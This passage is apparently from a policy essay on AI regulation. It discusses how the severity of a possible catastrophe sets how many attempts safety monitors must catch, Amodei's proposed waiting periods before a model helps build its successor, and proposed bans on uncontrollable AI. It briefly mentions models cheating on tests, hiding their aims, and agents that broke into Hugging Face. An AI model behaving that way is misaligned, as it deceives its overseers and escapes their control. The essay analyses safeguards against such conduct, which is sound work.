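The severity level also affects the condition for passing the first limit, which is that people can still monitor the models. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of attempting something disastrous, and monitors must catch enough attempts to keep the risk within the British line. If the attempt could kill 1,000 people, the line allows a yearly chance of one in 100,000, so the monitors have to catch 99 per cent. If it could kill 10 million, the line allows one in a billion, and they have to catch 99.9999 per cent. Two companies could agree that their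 models must be "monitorable" and still differ by a factor of 10,000 in the share of attempts that monitors may miss.

Altman wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Most people would want to know what such a system could do to them before deciding what level of intelligence they are comfortable with.

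Amodei's proposals differ in how much they depend on a severity level. One that hardly depends on it is his proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve its successor. In a passage quoted by Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, he writes that the wait would act as a "control rod" on AI that speeds up its own development. A regulator can enforce a waiting period without deciding whether the worst outcome is 1,000 deaths or extinction.

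The wait could also restore some of the time that faster research takes away. If two generations separate the catastrophe limit from the extinction limit, and each needs its predecessor's help, two waits add 120 to 180 days to a gap that might otherwise last eight weeks. A company could shorten this by using an older model during the waits. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic's own trial of the idea lasts 14 days per model, and staff may still use the model for safety and security research during that time if they have confirmed that it is safe to use inside the company. This keeps much of the useful-but-safe range open, because it restricts how people use a model rather than how capable it is.

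The length of the wait still reflects a judgement about harm. Ninety days might be long enough to detect that a model cheats on tests, but far too short to detect that one is hiding its aims well. Mynavi News reports that Amodei would let the regulator extend the wait.

Amodei's other proposals leave the choice of severity even less explicit. Authorities could block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to society, or that reaches a given level of ability without safeguards to match. Whoever applied the law would have to decide what is unacceptable and which safeguards match. In June he had been more specific about the kinds of harm, but not the amounts. He wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported.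 His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), also lists serious economic disruption as a risk, which a regulator could measure in lost jobs rather than deaths.

It can be reasonable to leave specific amounts of harm out of a law. Legislators who would never agree on a number of deaths may still agree to stop unacceptable risks, and a regulator can adjust its standard as evidence comes in. But a vague standard is easier to game, and it lets the company that writes the first report propose the severity level. Mowshowitz worries that companies could write risk reports that satisfy the law and reveal little, and notes that Anthropic already has one framework for California's law and another for its own decisions.

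Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a law that names the harm. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote in response to Amodei's essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such a ban would make loss of control the severity level and leave no room to weigh benefits. Which models it covered would depend on how the law defined control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were out of control under the EU's definition, so a ban that used it would cover models that companies had already built by the summer of 2026. They were not out of control under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a ban that used that one might not apply to any model yet.
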